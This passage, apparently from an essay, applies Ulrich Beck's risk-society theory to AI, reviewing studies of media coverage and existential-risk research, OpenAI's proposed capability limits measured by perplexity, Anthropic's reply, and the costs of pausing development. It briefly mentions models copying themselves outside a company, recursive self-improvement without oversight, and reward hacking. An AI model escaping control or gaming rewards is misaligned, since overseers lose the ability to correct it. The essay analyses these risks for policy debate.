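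Vulpe, Rughiniș and colleagues, in *AI and cybersecurity*, examined how the technology magazine *WIRED* covered the subject between March 2023 and April 2024. They found 138 articles, chose 30 and sorted the paragraphs into themes, guided by Beck's theory. As he would have predicted, the dangers in the coverage crossed borders, were hard to detect and fell most heavily on vulnerable people, while individual users were expected to protect themselves, for example by installing updates.

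This is weak evidence for Beck, since the researchers favoured articles whose titles announced a risk and then looked for his categories in them. Some of the 30 articles were hardly about AI, such as one on a leak of Toyota's vehicle data. Their finding about whose opinions *WIRED* printed is more useful because it did not depend on the theory. The magazine mostly quoted officials, security experts and company representatives, and few people from outside the West. The only ordinary victim it quoted was an anonymous person in Turkey who had lost a fortune in cryptocurrency. Beck would have seen this as a case of unequal power to define risk.

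In *Risk Society and AI*, a 2025 workshop position paper, Følstad and Brandtzaeg drew on Beck to argue that developers and regulators usually assess one AI system at a time, although the harm may come from many systems together. Suppose students write their essays with ten different chatbots, each of which has passed its own assessment. None of those assessments would show whether students were still learning to write.

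They also concluded that researchers should share questions, data and analyses in an open "commons", so that the public can see people working on the dangers. They hoped this would build trust. Beck was less sure, because he thought public disputes between scientists had also taught laypeople to doubt them. Følstad and Brandtzaeg wrote that Beck did not address digital technology or AI, overlooking the 2006 lecture and the chapter on digital risk. They also thought AI had no clearly responsible actors, but investigators traced the July attack to a single company.

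Sociologists have begun to take up the larger danger. *A sociology without humans* (2026), published in *Current Sociology* in March, discusses AI "as a threat to humanity" and calls for sociological reflection on the huge investment in systems with increasing agency. Baş (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Human and Society*, used Beck to warn that relationships between people might give way to relationships with machines, but offered no data.

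Bareis and his colleagues are much more critical of the whole debate. In September 2024 they searched two academic databases for papers on AI and existential risk. Removing duplicates and irrelevant results left 81 papers, and at least two of the three researchers read each one. Hardly any discussed what the predicted systems would depend on, such as chips, investment, companies and politics. Many simply assumed that machines would become conscious. Bareis and his colleagues thought that numerical probabilities made speculation seem objective, and that attention to distant futures took attention away from present problems. They wanted researchers to focus less on the worst possible outcome and more on how AI is embedded in society.

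Beck would have agreed about companies and politics. But he also said that once a disaster is beyond compensation, people have to supplement science with imagination and suspicion. The review also covers only peer-reviewed papers up to September 2024, although it notes that most of the debate takes place elsewhere. It therefore leaves out laboratory tests and incident reports, which are now the best evidence that control can fail.

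Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan took a middle position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think that people and organizations will set the pace of its effects. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that this ends in superintelligence. They want institutional reform, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence. Resilience is a good defence against fraud, cyberattacks and perhaps epidemics, but a poor one against a disaster that nobody survives. Whether their advice is enough therefore depends on how likely such a disaster is, and experts cannot agree on that.

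### What the theory asks for

Beck left no programme for AI, but his account of reflexive modernization implies four demands:

- Whoever builds a dangerous technology must show that it is safe. Outsiders should not have to prove the danger first.
- Where one failure could be irreversible, developers should take steps that they can undo. Beck said that trial and error breaks down for some technologies, because nobody can permit "just a small amount" of them.
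- Experts should argue in public, and critics should have access to the evidence.
- Companies and governments should be able to limit themselves, because they are a source of the danger as well as its managers.

Beck exaggerated when he included nuclear energy among the technologies that nobody can permit in small amounts, since many countries run only a few reactors. AI developers can also start small, by giving a new model to a few hundred users and withdrawing it if something goes wrong. A developer can no longer withdraw a model once it publishes the weights, and it might lose that ability earlier if the model could copy itself to computers outside the company.

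### OpenAI's limits and Anthropic's reply

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman propose that AI companies agree on limits to how capable AI may become compared with people, and demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as confidence in the safeguards grows and as people become more capable.

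A limit needs a measure. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported. Developers first train a model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. Its perplexity depends on the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next:

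loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

perplexity = e^loss

Here N is the number of words and p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first correct word. If it gave one word a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8, the loss is about 1.39 and the perplexity is 4, the same as guessing each time among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's own figures and offered to collaborate. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss describes the model before reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward the model for solving problems and completing tasks. Kaplan thought a limit on loss would push companies to do more of this training.

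That could be a serious side effect, because models learn reward hacking at this stage. A rule meant to slow dangerous development might therefore increase the share of training that teaches a behaviour people fear.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the size of the loophole from models whose weights are public. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a general ability index rose about 52 per cent as fast as the scores of the best public models, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the leading models gained ten points a year, a company that never lowered its perplexity would still gain about five. Under a cap, a twenty-point gain would then take almost four years instead of two. Ivanov did not know whether this would hold for the leading companies' private models, especially if a cap made them put all their effort into later training.

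Both proposals partly meet Beck's demand about proof. OpenAI's plan puts the burden of proof on the developer, which has to show that its safeguards work before it goes further. But Kaplan describes Pachocki's version as one that companies could adopt individually, each promising not to cross a limit until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Unless an outsider judges whether a company has reached that point, the company still decides what counts as proof.

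The step-by-step approach also suits Beck's concern about irreversible failure, provided that each step gives a warning that people can survive. The danger Kaplan most wants to avoid, recursive self-improvement without human oversight, might not give one. If AI systems could take several steps before anyone examined the first, a company could follow the procedure on paper while losing control of it. Anthropic's proposed public measures address this more directly than perplexity does, because they track how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

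The exchange did well on public argument. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki admitting that the figures would help competitors see where OpenAI stood. A rival answered with its own data in less than two weeks, and before that an outsider had tested one of the main objections. This is a good example of what Beck calls reflexive scientization, in which scientists openly dispute a problem that science created. But few people can follow an argument about loss curves, and the participants were mostly insiders or specialists, much like the people *WIRED* quoted.

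The proposals are weakest on self-limitation. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, although their company exists to build it. In the same post, they called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous system without them. Beck recommended "golden handcuffs" for states, dense ties that give all states back some control by binding each one. A binding agreement could do the same for AI companies, since none would have to fear that restraint would only help its rivals. A voluntary promise offers much less protection, because any company can take it back when the race is close.

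### The price of precaution

The main objection to Beck's advice is that precaution can also do harm, and he gave no rule for deciding when its benefits outweigh that harm. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strict precautionary principle forbids everything, including precaution, because every choice carries some danger.

After Fukushima, Beck served on an ethics commission on energy appointed by the German government, which in May 2011 recommended giving up nuclear power within a decade. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha later estimated that replacing the lost electricity, mostly by burning coal and gas, caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. The commission may still have been right, since closing the reactors also removed a small chance of a nuclear disaster in the middle of Europe. Beck's theory explains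 why Germans feared that disaster, but it offers no way to weigh it against the deaths from air pollution.

His own lecture contains a worse example. He described the Iraq War as at least partly an attempt to keep terrorists from obtaining weapons of mass destruction, when nobody could know whether they would. He conceded that a decision to do nothing would also have rested on ignorance, and he left the dilemma unresolved. The invaders found no stockpiles of such weapons, and the war killed well over 100,000 people.

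The same problem arises with AI, which OpenAI's post says is already helping to find medical treatments. Suppose pausing development for a year would delay medicines that would have saved 5 million lives. The table shows how many of today's eight billion people the pause would save on average, depending on how likely extinction is and how much of that risk the pause removes.

| Chance of extinction without a pause | Pause removes half the risk | Pause removes a hundredth of the risk |
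|---|---|---|
| 0.05 per cent | 2 million | 40,000 |
| 5 per cent | 200 million | 4 million |
| 25 per cent | 1 billion | 20 million |

If the pause removes half the risk, it is worthwhile for anyone who puts the chance of extinction above 0.125 per cent, which includes nearly everybody quoted above. If it removes only a hundredth of the risk, it is worthwhile only for those who put the chance above 6.25 per cent, so the typical researcher in the 2023 survey would refuse it and Amodei would accept. Whether a pause would work therefore matters as much as how likely disaster is, and there is even less research on whether it would work.

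Beck's concern with irreversible harm helps when the numbers are close. It is a reason to lean towards caution, because a company can end a pause after a year but nobody can reverse an extinction. It is not a rule, though, because a pause can also do irreversible harm if patients die waiting for a medicine or a rival that keeps going gains a lead that nobody can close. Beck would probably have left the choice to a public debate in which the people exposed to both dangers had a say. Altman and Brockman, by contrast, addressed their proposal to other AI companies.
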